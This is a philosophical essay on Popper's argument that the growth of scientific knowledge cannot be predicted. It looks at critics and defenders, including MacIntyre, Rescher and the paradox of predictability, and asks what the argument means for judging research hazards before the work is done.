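# Whether the Future Growth of Knowledge Can Be Predicted, and What That Means for Judging Research Hazards in Advance

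## Popper's claim and the decisions it bears on

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) held, on what he took to be purely logical grounds, that nobody can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He aimed this claim at theories of history, particularly Marxism, but it bears just as much on how funders, governments and laboratories decide whether a line of research is too dangerous to start. They must decide before the research has produced anything, so they seem to need the foresight that Popper thought impossible.

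### Historicism

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper (1957) used "historicism" to mean an approach to social science that aims mainly at historical prediction and hopes to achieve it by finding the rhythms, patterns, laws or trends beneath the course of events. He deliberately chose an uncommon word to avoid quarrels over what it "really" means. He had in mind large predictions, about the fate of classes, nations and civilisations. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) lists the thinkers Popper counted as historicists, including the optimists Comte, Hegel and Marx and the pessimists Plato and Oswald Spengler, author of *The Decline of the West*.

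Historicists took astronomy as their model, arguing that if people can predict solar eclipses long in advance, they should be able to predict revolutions. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) stated their case as the claim that a social scientist in 1780 who knew half as much about society as the Babylonian astrologers knew about the sky should have been able to predict the French Revolution. On this view, the job of politics is to ease the "birthpangs" of changes that will come anyway. Popper had briefly been a Marxist in his teens, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, but he came to think historicism was mistaken, and also dangerous because it lends itself to authoritarian planning.

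Popper had the main outline of his criticism of historicism by about 1935 and published it in the journal *Economica* in 1944 and 1945. That version argued only that historicism is a poor method that produces no results. He later claimed that historicism is logically impossible, and summarised this claim in a preface when the articles appeared as an English book in 1957.

### The argument of the preface

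The preface compresses the argument into five statements. In paraphrase:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science of society that would support historical predictions as theoretical physics supports physical ones.
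5. So historicism aims at something unattainable, and it collapses.

McDonough points out that only the first two are premises, and that each of the others follows from those before it. Few people will dispute that knowledge influences history, and McDonough gives antibiotics as an example. Popper thought that even someone who regards ideas as by-products of material conditions has to accept this premise. McDonough uses Thomas Malthus to show how the two premises lead to the conclusion. Malthus reasoned from a finite food supply and a growing population that mass starvation was coming, but he could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births.

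The argument therefore depends on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge. Popper called this the decisive step and reasoned that if knowledge grows, we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. Someone who clearly understood in 1957 what the internet would be and how it would work would have made it part of the knowledge of 1957, so it would no longer have been a future discovery. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* takes Popper's "knowledge" to mean, roughly, whatever people accept as part of science, mathematics and other disciplines, so it need not be certain.

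Popper found the one-sentence reason convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. For the proof, he referred readers to a 1950 paper that no longer satisfied him and a longer treatment that he eventually published in 1982 as *The Open Universe*. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

### Prediction and prophecy

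Popper thought some forecasting was still possible. In the same preface, he accepts that economists, for example, can test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument excludes predictions of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge could influence them, and that extent varies. The number of forty-year-olds in a country twenty years from now depends mostly on people who are already alive, and only a little on medicine that nobody has invented yet. New knowledge could have much more influence on what jobs those people will do.

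In the main text of the book, Popper draws a related distinction between prophecy and technological prediction. A prophecy forecasts an event that people cannot prevent, such as a typhoon, though they may be able to take shelter from it. A technological prediction states what people must do to get a certain result. For example, an engineer may tell people that a shelter will withstand a typhoon only if they build it in a certain way, say with reinforced concrete supports on its north side. The engineer's prediction does not imply that a typhoon will come.

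The later essay in *Conjectures and Refutations* distinguishes conditional predictions from unconditional prophecies by their form. A conditional prediction is a claim that something will happen if stated conditions are met. For example, the water in a kettle will boil if it reaches a certain temperature, and a black market will develop if goods are short, prices are controlled and nobody punishes offenders. An unconditional prophecy is a claim that something will happen, with no conditions stated. Popper considered some such prophecies scientific. A doctor who has diagnosed scarlet fever can say outright that the patient will get a rash, because the doctor has both a conditional prediction from medicine and evidence that its condition holds.

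Long-term prediction of this kind works only for systems that are, in Popper's words, isolated, stationary and recurrent. The solar system meets these conditions because empty space protects it from interference, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses. Human society keeps changing and mostly does not repeat itself, and Popper mentioned new scientific discoveries as one source of unprecedented situations.

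### Laws and trends

Popper also thought that historicists mistook trends for laws. A law holds everywhere and always, while a trend describes what has happened in some place over some period and lasts only as long as its conditions do. A population, for example, may grow for centuries and then start to shrink within a few decades.

Popper's account of explanation shows why the difference between laws and trends matters. Explaining why a thread broke requires a law (threads of this structure break under any weight over one pound) and a statement of the conditions (someone hung two pounds on this one). A trend also depends on both. Popper imagined that astronomers found all the planets drifting slowly towards the sun. Newton's physics could explain the drift if a thin gas between the planets was slowing them down. The drift would continue for as long as the gas remained, but no law of nature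 guarantees that the gas will remain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no prediction of any kind can rest on a trend, which is a stronger claim than Popper made. Popper granted that a trend can support predictions much as a law does, once somebody has explained it and has reason to expect its conditions to persist. He objected to "absolute" trends, which supposedly carry history forward whatever happens. He advised people to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. Historicists, he complained, could not do this: "The poverty of historicism, we might say, is a poverty of imagination" (quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*).

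People already disagree about whether AI can be forecast in the way climate can. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that predicting climate change and predicting dangerous AI differ only in degree. Both, Daniel said, can use statements such as "if Moore's law continued, we could buy a brain's worth of computing power for so many dollars by such a year". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Masrani replied in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an attack on the view that the far future should dominate our moral priorities. Masrani argued that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, such as the one that fixes how much water vapour warm air can hold, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which can stop.

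Popper's own text does not fully support either of them. Daniel's sentence is a conditional prediction, and Popper did not object to those. But anyone who wants to act on the sentence needs a reason to expect its "if" clause to hold, and whether chips go on improving depends on inventions still to come. Masrani is right that laws and trends differ, although a trend with a good explanation is a better basis for prediction than this reply suggests. Climate forecasts also depend more on future inventions than the contrast suggests, since the warming in 2100 depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit, and new technology will affect that.

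### The decision

Suppose a research council receives a proposal to redesign a bacterium to live in places where no bacterium lives now. The applicants expect useful results, but a reviewer worries that the organism might escape and spread. The council can fund the work, delay it until somebody has studied the risks, or reject it. Any of these choices relies on a hazard judgment, which is a claim about the harm that the results of a line of research could do, made before the research is carried out.

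The council has to decide before the research is done, because once the results exist it may be too late to keep them out of circulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one. But if the fear is groundless, refusing the grant may prevent the discovery of a medicine or a cleaner industrial process, and nobody will ever know exactly what was lost.

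Popper meant his claim to cover machines as well as people. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface as saying that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can foresee its own future results. Popper added that because the argument is purely logical, it applies to predictors of any complexity, and also to a "society" of interacting predictors. On that reading, a panel of experts, a forecasting tournament and a team of AI agents are all in the same position as a single scientist. An AI system can read far more of the literature than any committee and follow up many more possibilities, but under Popper's argument neither this nor a faster computer would let it foresee its own future results.

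Still, the claim is worded narrowly. It covers only a predictor's own future results, while the council wants to know about other people's experiments. The council also need not predict an experiment's results to judge its hazards.

### Four things a forecast can be about

"Predicting the growth of knowledge" can mean several different tasks, and it helps to separate them before asking whether Popper's argument touches them all.

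A content forecast specifies what a future discovery will be, not only that somebody will make one. In 1900, a full content forecast of television would have had to explain how to send a moving picture through the air. As Mises Wire notes, some people at the beginning of the twentieth century did predict television without knowing how to build a set, though it is debatable how much of the content they had predicted.

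A posed question is one that people have the concepts to ask but can't yet answer. In the early 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from its calculated path, and they could already ask whether an unknown planet was pulling on it and where that planet was. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each worked out an answer from Newton's mechanics before anyone had knowingly seen Neptune. The council's question about its bacterium may also be a posed question, if the reviewer can say precisely what would have to be true for the organism to spread.

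Other forecasts are about pace. Daniel's sentence about the price of computing power, for example, gives a date by which chips will reach a certain performance, without describing how engineers will achieve it.

Finally, a forecast may set a limit on what any discovery could do. For example, Popper restated the second law of thermodynamics as a warning to engineers: "You cannot build a machine which is 100 per cent efficient". Anyone who accepts the law can apply the warning to engines nobody has designed yet, without guessing how they will work. Proposals to map future technologies involve working out what the same physical laws permit.

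Real warnings tend to mix these kinds of claim. One example is the sentence "Within ten years this research will give us a pathogen that could kill most of humanity." "Within ten years" is a claim about pace. That the research will lead to a particular sort of pathogen is a claim about content, unless biologists can already describe the organism and are only asking whether it would be viable. In that case it is a posed question. "Could kill most of humanity" assumes that nothing in biology or physics limits the death toll to less than that. Someone might have good evidence for one of these claims and none for the others.

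## Whether predicting a discovery means already having made it

Popper's one-sentence reason, that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow, looks most convincing when it is aimed at content forecasts. It has three premises:

1. Anyone who predicts exactly what a later discovery will be must be able to state it now.
2. Anyone who can state it now, with good reason to think it true, already knows it.
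3. If somebody already knows it, nobody can discover it for the first time later.

It follows that nobody can predict by rational methods exactly what people will later discover for the first time. The middle premise is the weak point, because people can have good reason to believe a statement long before anyone discovers that it is true.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an example. In the 1630s Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. By 1993 computers had confirmed this for every such n up to four million. A mathematician who predicted that year that somebody would prove the theorem rather than refute it would have had good grounds, and could have stated the result exactly. But the mathematician would not have had the proof, which Andrew Wiles completed in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor.

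So the argument fails when people can already state the claim and lack only the proof or the experiment. It is stronger when nobody can yet state the claim.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The best-known version of the argument, which concerns discoveries of that sort, comes from the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. He attended Popper's lectures as a student in London in the 1940s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In one chapter of *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argues against the idea that social scientists can supply managers and officials with law-like predictions, and gives four reasons why human affairs will always be partly unpredictable. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline from Dallas Baptist University, lists three of them as people's uncertainty about their own future decisions, the game-like way they exploit each other's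 ignorance, and pure chance. The fourth is conceptual innovation, which MacIntyre illustrates with an example he credits to Popper.

In an imagined Old Stone Age conversation, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realizes with dismay that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the speaker has just done so by describing it.

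MacIntyre concludes more generally that nobody can predict an invention or discovery that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept. His argument assumes less than Popper's. Popper's argument depends on what people know, and therefore on evidence, while MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker needs no evidence that a wheel would work. But MacIntyre's argument applies only to discoveries that consist mainly of a new concept, so it covers fewer cases than Popper's.

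MacIntyre also held that people may be able to explain an innovation afterwards even though nobody could have predicted it. This is possible because a historian explaining why the wheel appeared when it did already knows what a wheel is.

MacIntyre had made a broader claim about unpredictability nine years before *After Virtue*. *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972) argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically are bound to fail. Two replies appeared the same year. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of this but thought the argument did not need unpredictability. In Taylor's view, many human events are unpredictable because they partly consist of how the people involved interpret themselves. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*,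 rejected MacIntyre's position and pointed out that it would leave no room for any social science. This unwelcome consequence doesn't show where the argument goes wrong. In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre accepted that social scientists can make useful generalisations, as long as nobody mistakes them for laws.

### Questions that nobody can ask yet

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012) reached a similar conclusion by looking at how science changes. In *The problem of future knowledge*, he sees no inherent difficulty in predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery. The difficulty is in saying what the discovery will be. We can expect future science to predict and control nature better than ours does, but we cannot say how.

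Rescher adds that forecasters don't know many of the questions future researchers will ask, let alone the answers. The ancients knew swords well, but they could not have asked whether a sword contained carbon or conducted electricity. They did not know the half-life of californium (the time in which half of a sample of that radioactive element decays) and would not have understood the answer if told. Aristotle would have had to learn science from the beginning to understand modern genetics.

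We already have some of the knowledge that people will have in the future, because they will keep part of what we know now. They will still know that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and at least roughly how fast sound travels. But nobody can say how large a share of future knowledge this will be. Rescher contrasts knowledge with oil. Geologists can estimate how much oil remains to be found because they know the size of the Earth, but there is no comparable total for knowledge.

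### Detail against security

Rescher also says that, other things being equal, any forecast is less secure the more detailed it is. If we estimate that a tree is about 25 feet tall, we may be quite sure that its height is within 5 feet of that, and virtually certain that it is within 10. We can be completely sure that it is between one inch and 100 yards.

Adding claims to a forecast cannot make it more probable. The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, so it can never be higher than the probability of A alone. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody will find a new class of antibiotic within ten years. If somebody does, there is a 40% chance that it will come from a soil bacterium, and if it comes from one, a 25% chance that it will work by attacking the cell wall. The forecast that includes all three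 claims has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 9%.

MacIntyre argues that some forecasts are impossible, while Rescher's rule is only that a forecast becomes less secure as it becomes more detailed. A forecaster may accept that loss of security, and a research council has to accept some of it. "Something from this laboratory may one day hurt somebody" is about as secure as a forecast can be, but it doesn't help the council decide on a grant. But a warning that describes an accident step by step may sound more convincing than a vague one, even though each step makes it less likely to be right.

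Rescher goes further and claims that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is. This is partly a matter of definition, since he counts unpredictability as part of importance. The claim doesn't carry over to hazards, where importance depends on how much harm a discovery could do. A new pathogen could be entirely foreseeable and still very important.

### Is the argument trivial?

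An article in Mises Wire objects that Popper's claim is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have later but don't have now, then nobody has it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells students they won't know the answers to some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's argument doesn't show that people will ever know anything we don't know now.

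One could reply that Popper never tried to prove that knowledge would grow, and that his one-sentence reason covers only what follows if it does. The evidence that knowledge will grow comes from history, and the article accepts from it that growth is likely. But Popper's conclusion then depends on a premise about the world as well as on logic, so it is not the purely logical result he said it was.

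One could dispute the premise, or at least the part about new concepts. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that additions to a science become less and less valuable. In the early days of chemistry, he wrote, William Wollaston could make great discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, while a thousand well-equipped chemists of Peirce's own time could not match them. If that pattern held everywhere, future science would mostly add detail to the framework we already have, and forecasting would be much easier. Rescher answers that science keeps changing the framework itself. He also argues that nobody could ever establish that the changes had stopped, because the lack of a good reason to expect more change isn't itself a good reason to expect none.

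The objection still weakens Popper's argument somewhat. Anything that people manage to foresee stops counting as future knowledge in his sense, so his claim would remain true even if forecasters could write nine tenths of the textbooks of 2100. We therefore cannot use the argument to determine how much of what people will later learn is unpredictable.

Mises Wire also argues that even if we cannot know everything important about the future, we may know some things, and one might be that capitalism is doomed. A follower of Popper could reply that an unforeseen discovery might save it. That reply is only as good as the reasons for thinking a discovery could do so. Each new forecast needs its own reasons, because nobody expects a discovery to change some forecasts, such as the date of Easter next year.

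### Having a concept without having the discovery

Another objection is that people often describe things long before anyone can make them. The myth of Icarus describes human flight, Jules Verne wrote about flying machines, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel three decades before anyone built one.

MacIntyre anticipated the examples of Icarus and Verne. He answered that anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them to get a flying machine. The result may be new, but it is not radically new, so it is not a counter-example. This answer saves the argument by limiting it to radically new inventions, and that limit may exclude even the wheel. A Stone Age carpenter could have known about round logs, poles and sledges, and a cart is arguably a combination of these.

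The real history of the wheel is also a problem for MacIntyre's example. Pickens, in *Why Did It Take So Long To Invent the Wheel?*, summarises a report that dates the wheel and axle to about 3500 BC, when people were already casting alloys and building canals and sailing boats. The hard part was working out how to attach a stable platform to a rolling cylinder, rather than thinking of the cylinder itself. The archaeologist David Anthony calls the wheel-and-axle concept the stroke of brilliance. The word "concept" gives MacIntyre some support, because a speaker who described only a rolling disc would have left out the part that mattered. But MacIntyre's speaker is unsure about the axle, and even a complete description would not have told anyone how to carve a hub that turns freely without wobbling.

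A discovery can include a concept, evidence that the concept applies to something real, and the skill to put it into practice. MacIntyre's argument is only about the concept. Once people have the concept, they can ask whether what it describes is possible, but they may get the answer wrong, as the physicist Robert Millikan did when he judged it highly unlikely that there was much subatomic energy to tap.

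This matters to the council because a reviewer usually needs only the concept to raise a concern. For example, a reviewer can describe an organism that spreads through soil even if they don't know how to build it.

### New combinations of known parts

MacIntyre's answer about flying machines leads to a further objection. If most inventions combine parts that people already know, then most are not radically new, and his argument does not apply to them.

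In principle, somebody could list such inventions in advance. With 1,000 known parts, there are 499,500 ways to choose two, about 166 million ways to choose three and about 8 trillion ways to choose five. It is logically possible for the next great invention to be on this list, but it would be among trillions of useless combinations, and a forecaster would need knowledge, time and luck to find it.

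A defender of the argument can reply that the list of parts keeps growing. Adding one new part to the thousand creates 499,500 new combinations of three. Nobody could have listed any of them before having the concept of the new part. If the part is something like the transistor, the combinations that include it may matter more than all the others.

This is a fair reply, but surprising discoveries do not always need new parts. One of Rescher's own examples is Louis Pasteur's work on chicken cholera. Pasteur accidentally inoculated some chickens with a weak culture, and they fell ill but recovered. When he later gave them a fresh culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. The result was unexpected, as Rescher says, but anyone who worked on the disease could have asked beforehand whether a chicken that had survived a weak dose would also survive a strong one. Edward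 Jenner had protected people against smallpox by inoculating them with cowpox more than eighty years before.

Pasteur's question was therefore unasked, whereas a question about the half-life of californium would have been unaskable in his day. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments show only that unaskable questions are out of reach. People can reach an unasked question by thinking harder, consulting someone from another field or working through combinations. An unconceived mechanism, a way of causing harm that nobody has yet thought of, could be of either type.

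The line between them is not sharp, because "radically new" is a matter of degree. MacIntyre's speaker explains a wheel in Stone Age words, and students learn genetics starting from ordinary language. If a concept could not be explained in older terms, nobody could teach it. Perhaps we can say only that some concepts are many definitions away from any concept people have now, and that forecasters have almost no chance of guessing them.

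### What Popper's readers made of it

Philosophers have argued about Popper's case for decades. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 article whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid, and in 1985 he published a paper on good and bad arguments against historicism. Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper in *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge* (2004), where he reconstructed the argument and answered some of its critics. But he also concluded that the argument itself rests on a weak form of historicism.

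That charge is understandable, because Popper needs knowledge to keep growing and to keep influencing history, and these are general claims about the course of history that he has to project into the future. They even resemble a claim by G. A. Cohen, a defender of Marx. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995), an essay in a collection on Popper edited by Anthony O'Hear, discusses Cohen's version of Marxism, in which societies tend to develop their productive forces under normal conditions. A meteor that destroyed humanity would not refute Cohen, because a meteor strike is not a normal condition. Popper's premise needs a similar proviso, since knowledge will stop growing if nobody is left to do research.

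Popper's argument survives this charge because he accepted conditional predictions and can restate his premise as one: while people go on doing research, they will learn things that change what happens. But he then has to admit that at least one broad forecast about the growth of knowledge is reasonable. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* also cites a defence of social prediction by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger (1975) that emphasises the type of knowledge people will gain. For instance, a forecaster might expect better batteries without being able to predict their chemistry, and that may be enough to predict how people will travel.

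The same essay argues that uncertainty about the future does not by itself favour small, cautious steps. Popper's preference for them also relied on a moral premise, that avoiding pain matters more than pursuing happiness. Somebody who put happiness first might respond to the same uncertainty by taking more risks. So even if nobody can predict where a line of research will lead, the council still needs to decide how to weigh possible harms against possible benefits before it can fund or refuse anything.

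How much the argument weakens the social sciences depends on the standard we hold them to. The logical positivists, a school of philosophers active in the 1920s and 1930s, held that additions to scientific knowledge should pass tests of predictive success. Rosenberg (1993) kept this requirement in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*. By that standard, researchers in a field will struggle to show that they have learned anything if new inventions keep proving their predictions wrong.

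Some of Popper's admirers have stretched his argument too far. In *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, Masrani disputes the claim by Brett Hall, a science communicator, that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani points out that Popper's conclusion concerns the course of human history, and that people predict each other's behaviour all the time. A tenant who stops paying rent, for example, can expect the landlord to be upset. Masrani also argues by contradiction that if every prediction about people had to be wrong, we could reverse any of them to get a prediction about people that had to be right, which contradicts the premise.

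The proof refutes the claim that all such predictions are false, but Hall could have meant that no rational method supports them, which would still allow some to come true by luck. The landlord example is a better answer, because the tenant has good reasons for the prediction and no likely discovery would prove it wrong. *Can we predict the future course of history?* also sees no necessary conflict between Popper's argument and cliodynamics, the quantitative study of historical change, because Peter Turchin, who works in the field, disclaims unconditional predictions.

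### A test for forecasts

To find out whether the argument touches a particular forecast, we can check the terms in it:

1. Write the forecast as one sentence, including any date or number.
2. Add anything that it assumes nobody will discover.
3. Mark every term that present science cannot define. If people can define a thing only by the job it would do, replace its name with "something that does this job".
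4. Cross out the marked terms and read what is left.

An old forecast should be assessed using the science of its own time. Suppose somebody in 1800 had predicted that chemists would measure the half-life of californium. Nobody then had the concept of radioactive decay or of an element made in a laboratory, so both "half-life" and "californium" have to be removed. That leaves "chemists will measure something", which is true but worthless. Nobody wrote that sentence about californium in 1800, and by MacIntyre's argument, nobody could have. Real forecasts rarely fail so completely, because forecasters have to use words they already understand.

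Malthus's 1798 forecast of mass starvation, which McDonough uses to illustrate Popper's argument, contains only terms that made sense at the time, so none of them needs marking. But the forecast runs into trouble if we add the assumption that nobody will discover a way to grow far more food or to limit births. Some of the ways people later found depended on concepts Malthus did not have, such as the genetics behind modern crop breeding. He could define "a way to grow far more food" only by what it would achieve, and he could not survey everything that might achieve it. Without the assumption, he could predict only that people would starve if farming and family size stayed roughly as they were.

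In 1862, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long the Sun could keep shining on the heat it had gained as matter fell together under gravity. He concluded that people could not count on its light for many millions of years more, unless there were sources of heat then unknown. To his credit, he stated this assumption, but he could not say what an unknown source might be, because nobody yet had the concept of an atomic nucleus. His conditional forecast was reasonable, but the assumption that there was no other source turned out to be false. Nuclear fusion powers the Sun and will do so for roughly another five billion years.

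In a 1908 letter to *Nature*, the electrical engineer Alan Campbell Swinton proposed a way of seeing at a distance by electricity, using a beam of cathode rays (streams of electrons in a vacuum tube) at one end to scan the picture and another at the other end to redraw it. He warned that the transmitter needed something that would turn light and shade into a sufficiently varying current, and that perhaps no effect known at the time would do. That unknown component is the only part of his prediction that needs replacing, and he had practically replaced it himself by describing only what it had to do. The rest is a detailed prediction, conditional on finding the component, and it held up well. Engineers found what they needed, and in 1936 the BBC began broadcasting with electronic cameras.

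Kelvin and Campbell Swinton each allowed for a discovery that had not yet been made, but Campbell Swinton's description of it was much more useful. He could say what the missing piece had to do and where it would fit, so engineers could look for it, whereas Kelvin could say only that it would have to produce heat.

Passing the test shows only that people can investigate a forecast now, not that it is true. If the council's reviewer writes "this bacterium will escape and outgrow the microbes already living in the soil", biologists can define every term and start looking for evidence. They could not do that with "this work will lead to a kind of weapon nobody has imagined", because crossing out what nobody can define leaves "this work will lead to a weapon", with no indication of what the weapon would be or how the work would lead to it.

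### The conclusion that survives

The informal argument supports the claim that nobody can now predict a discovery by stating what it is if stating it requires a concept that nobody has yet worked out. People may still predict what such a discovery will do, as somebody in 1862 could have predicted that physicists would find another source of the Sun's heat. They may also predict that discoveries will come, or answer a posed question before anyone has confirmed the answer. Nobody can determine by logic alone how many future discoveries will require a concept not yet worked out, or how many of those could do serious harm.

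## Whether a more powerful or outside predictor could do it

Perhaps a better predictor could predict concepts that people cannot yet state. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an extreme case, an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could calculate the whole future from them. If strict laws determine every event, such an intellect could predict next century's scientific papers as easily as the next eclipse.

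Popper objected that science has to be done from inside the world, so he asked whether a physical machine could do what Laplace's intellect does. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper gave the machine every law of nature and the ability to carry out any relevant calculation, but made it part of the system it has to predict. This makes it an embedded predictor, whose predictions are events in the world. Popper set out to prove that no embedded predictor, however powerful, can predict all its own future results.

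The word "all" matters here. A chemist who knows the theory can often predict tomorrow's measurement, and Popper's proofs do not rule that out.

### Popper's proofs

Popper argued in his 1950 paper that this limit would exist even if Newton's physics were exactly true. Suppose we ask a machine to predict its own complete state an hour from now. It needs a complete description of its present state, but storing that description changes its memory, so the description is out of date. Adding a note about the change alters the memory again, and so on without end. Svozil notes in *Physical Unknowables* that Popper discussed the similar case of Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write about his life than to live it.

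This regress does not make full self-description impossible, since programmers can write a program that prints its own complete text. It is harder to keep a description of a working machine complete while also predicting what the machine will do before it does it.

*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) shows why it is hard for a computer to predict itself. Suppose a computer predicts its own memory at twice the speed of events, so that after 5 seconds it has the contents of its memory at 10 seconds. Those contents include a prediction for 20 seconds, which includes one for 40 seconds, and so on. A finite memory would have to hold an endless series of later states. Syrakos makes an exception for an idle computer, whose states are all the same. There are probably other exceptions, because a machine that repeats a cycle can describe its whole future briefly, but a machine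 doing research keeps producing something new.

Popper also used the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a machine today whether it will later be able to determine that all the information it then has is consistent. He argued that since the machine cannot determine this later, it cannot answer the question today either.

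Popper's idea of a predictor as a calculating machine draws a good deal on the work of Alan Turing, who in 1936 defined exactly what it means to follow a mechanical procedure. Turing also proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

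Popper returned to the argument in four sections of *The Open Universe*. In Section 20 he restates the argument about history, and in Section 21 he asks whether anyone could predict which theories people will accept or which new ones they will create. If people hear a prediction about what they will accept, it may influence them. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the Greek myth in which a prophecy helps to bring about the event it foretells. The prediction therefore has to stay secret, but a society trying to predict its own future would also have to predict that it will keep the secret, which may depend on things it has not yet learned.

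The main proof, in Section 22, relies on the fact that calculation takes time. Suppose we use an exact copy of a machine to predict the original's next result. If the copy works through the same steps at the same speed, it will finish when the original does, which is too late for a prediction.

Popper's argument still holds when a machine uses a shortcut to predict its own result, though only in the sense that the machine gets the result earlier than planned. Suppose a machine is going to add the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time. It can first use the formula n(n + 1)/2 to predict that the total will be 500,000,500,000. But it then already has the total, and the slow addition will only confirm it.

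Section 23 concludes that "scientific" determinism is false. This is the doctrine that a predictor inside the world could calculate any event to any desired precision. The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He had already rejected Laplace's picture because he thought nothing smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information.

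The proof also covers societies of predictors, because Popper treated interacting predictors as parts of one larger predictor. For example, if two laboratories read each other's results, each influences what the other does next, so neither can completely predict the other without predicting its own influence. Together, they are in the same position as a single machine trying to predict itself.

### A forecast that defeats itself

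Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2010) found Popper's 1950 arguments interesting but not fully convincing. They thought the arguments about self-description depended on limits to what a machine can store, and wanted a result that would hold without such limits. They also saw a way around the argument from Gödel. Engineers could build a machine that prints an error message whenever it receives a mathematical question, and the machine could then predict that response.

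They preferred an argument that the physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay and the philosopher Michael Scriven developed in the 1960s, now known as the paradox of predictability. In Rummens and Cuypers's version, a forecaster must print a prediction P, either 0 or 1, at a fixed time. A second system, the chooser, later performs an action A, also either 0 or 1. The forecast is correct if P = A.

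Now suppose that the chooser sees the forecast and always does the opposite, so that A = 1 − P. A correct forecast would require P = 1 − P. The only solution is P = ½, but the forecaster can print only 0 or 1.

The chooser does not need free will, since Syrakos writes it as a short computer program that takes a prediction of its output as input and prints the opposite. Anyone can read the code and know what it will print for either input. More knowledge doesn't help the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster prints 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. It can then work out that the chooser will print 1, but if it prints 1 instead, the chooser will print 0.

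In Scriven's own version, nobody has to reveal the forecast, because the chooser has the same information and calculating power as the forecaster and can work out the forecast, then do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the outcome depends on how much calculation each side can finish in time. This is a good reply to Scriven, since a slow chooser may have to act before it has worked out the forecast. But in Rummens and Cuypers's version, the chooser only has to read one digit and reverse it. A fast forecaster could still win by waiting until the chooser had no time to react, but that would hardly be a prediction, so Rummens and Cuypers fix the time at which the forecaster must print its answer.

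Takács argues that the deeper problem is self-prediction, and adapts an example from MacKay. Peter's computer predicts his decision from the state of his brain, and he reads the prediction on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so the prediction is based on a state his brain is no longer in. The prediction may therefore be wrong, but it need not be, since Peter may read that he will have tea and have tea anyway.

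### Predicting from inside and outside

Rummens and Cuypers explain the paradox by comparing an embedded predictor with an external one, which sits outside the world and affects nothing in it. Call the state of the world at the beginning U₀. In a world with strict laws, U₀ determines both the embedded forecaster's prediction and the chooser's action:

P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀)

Here g and h stand for whatever the laws produce from that starting state. An external predictor makes its own prediction, P*, which is correct if P* = A. It can always be correct, because nothing else determines P*, so it can calculate h(U₀) and set P* to the result. An embedded forecaster is correct if P = A, but the laws have already determined both values, and nothing guarantees that they will match. In the example where the forecaster prints 0 by default, P is 0 and A is 1. The external predictor can foresee both,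 so P* is 1.

Embedded predictors still succeed when their predictions hardly affect what they are predicting. Astronomers who calculate where Jupiter will be next year can ignore the gravitational pull of their computers. Researchers are harder to predict because they read forecasts and may change their work in response.

Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács supports, denies that being outside the world would help. If the external predictor follows a step-by-step procedure, a machine inside the world could follow it too, get the same answer and do the opposite of what was predicted. Gijsbers argues that this is the same contradiction as in Turing's proof. Rummens replied in 2024 that it was an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents.

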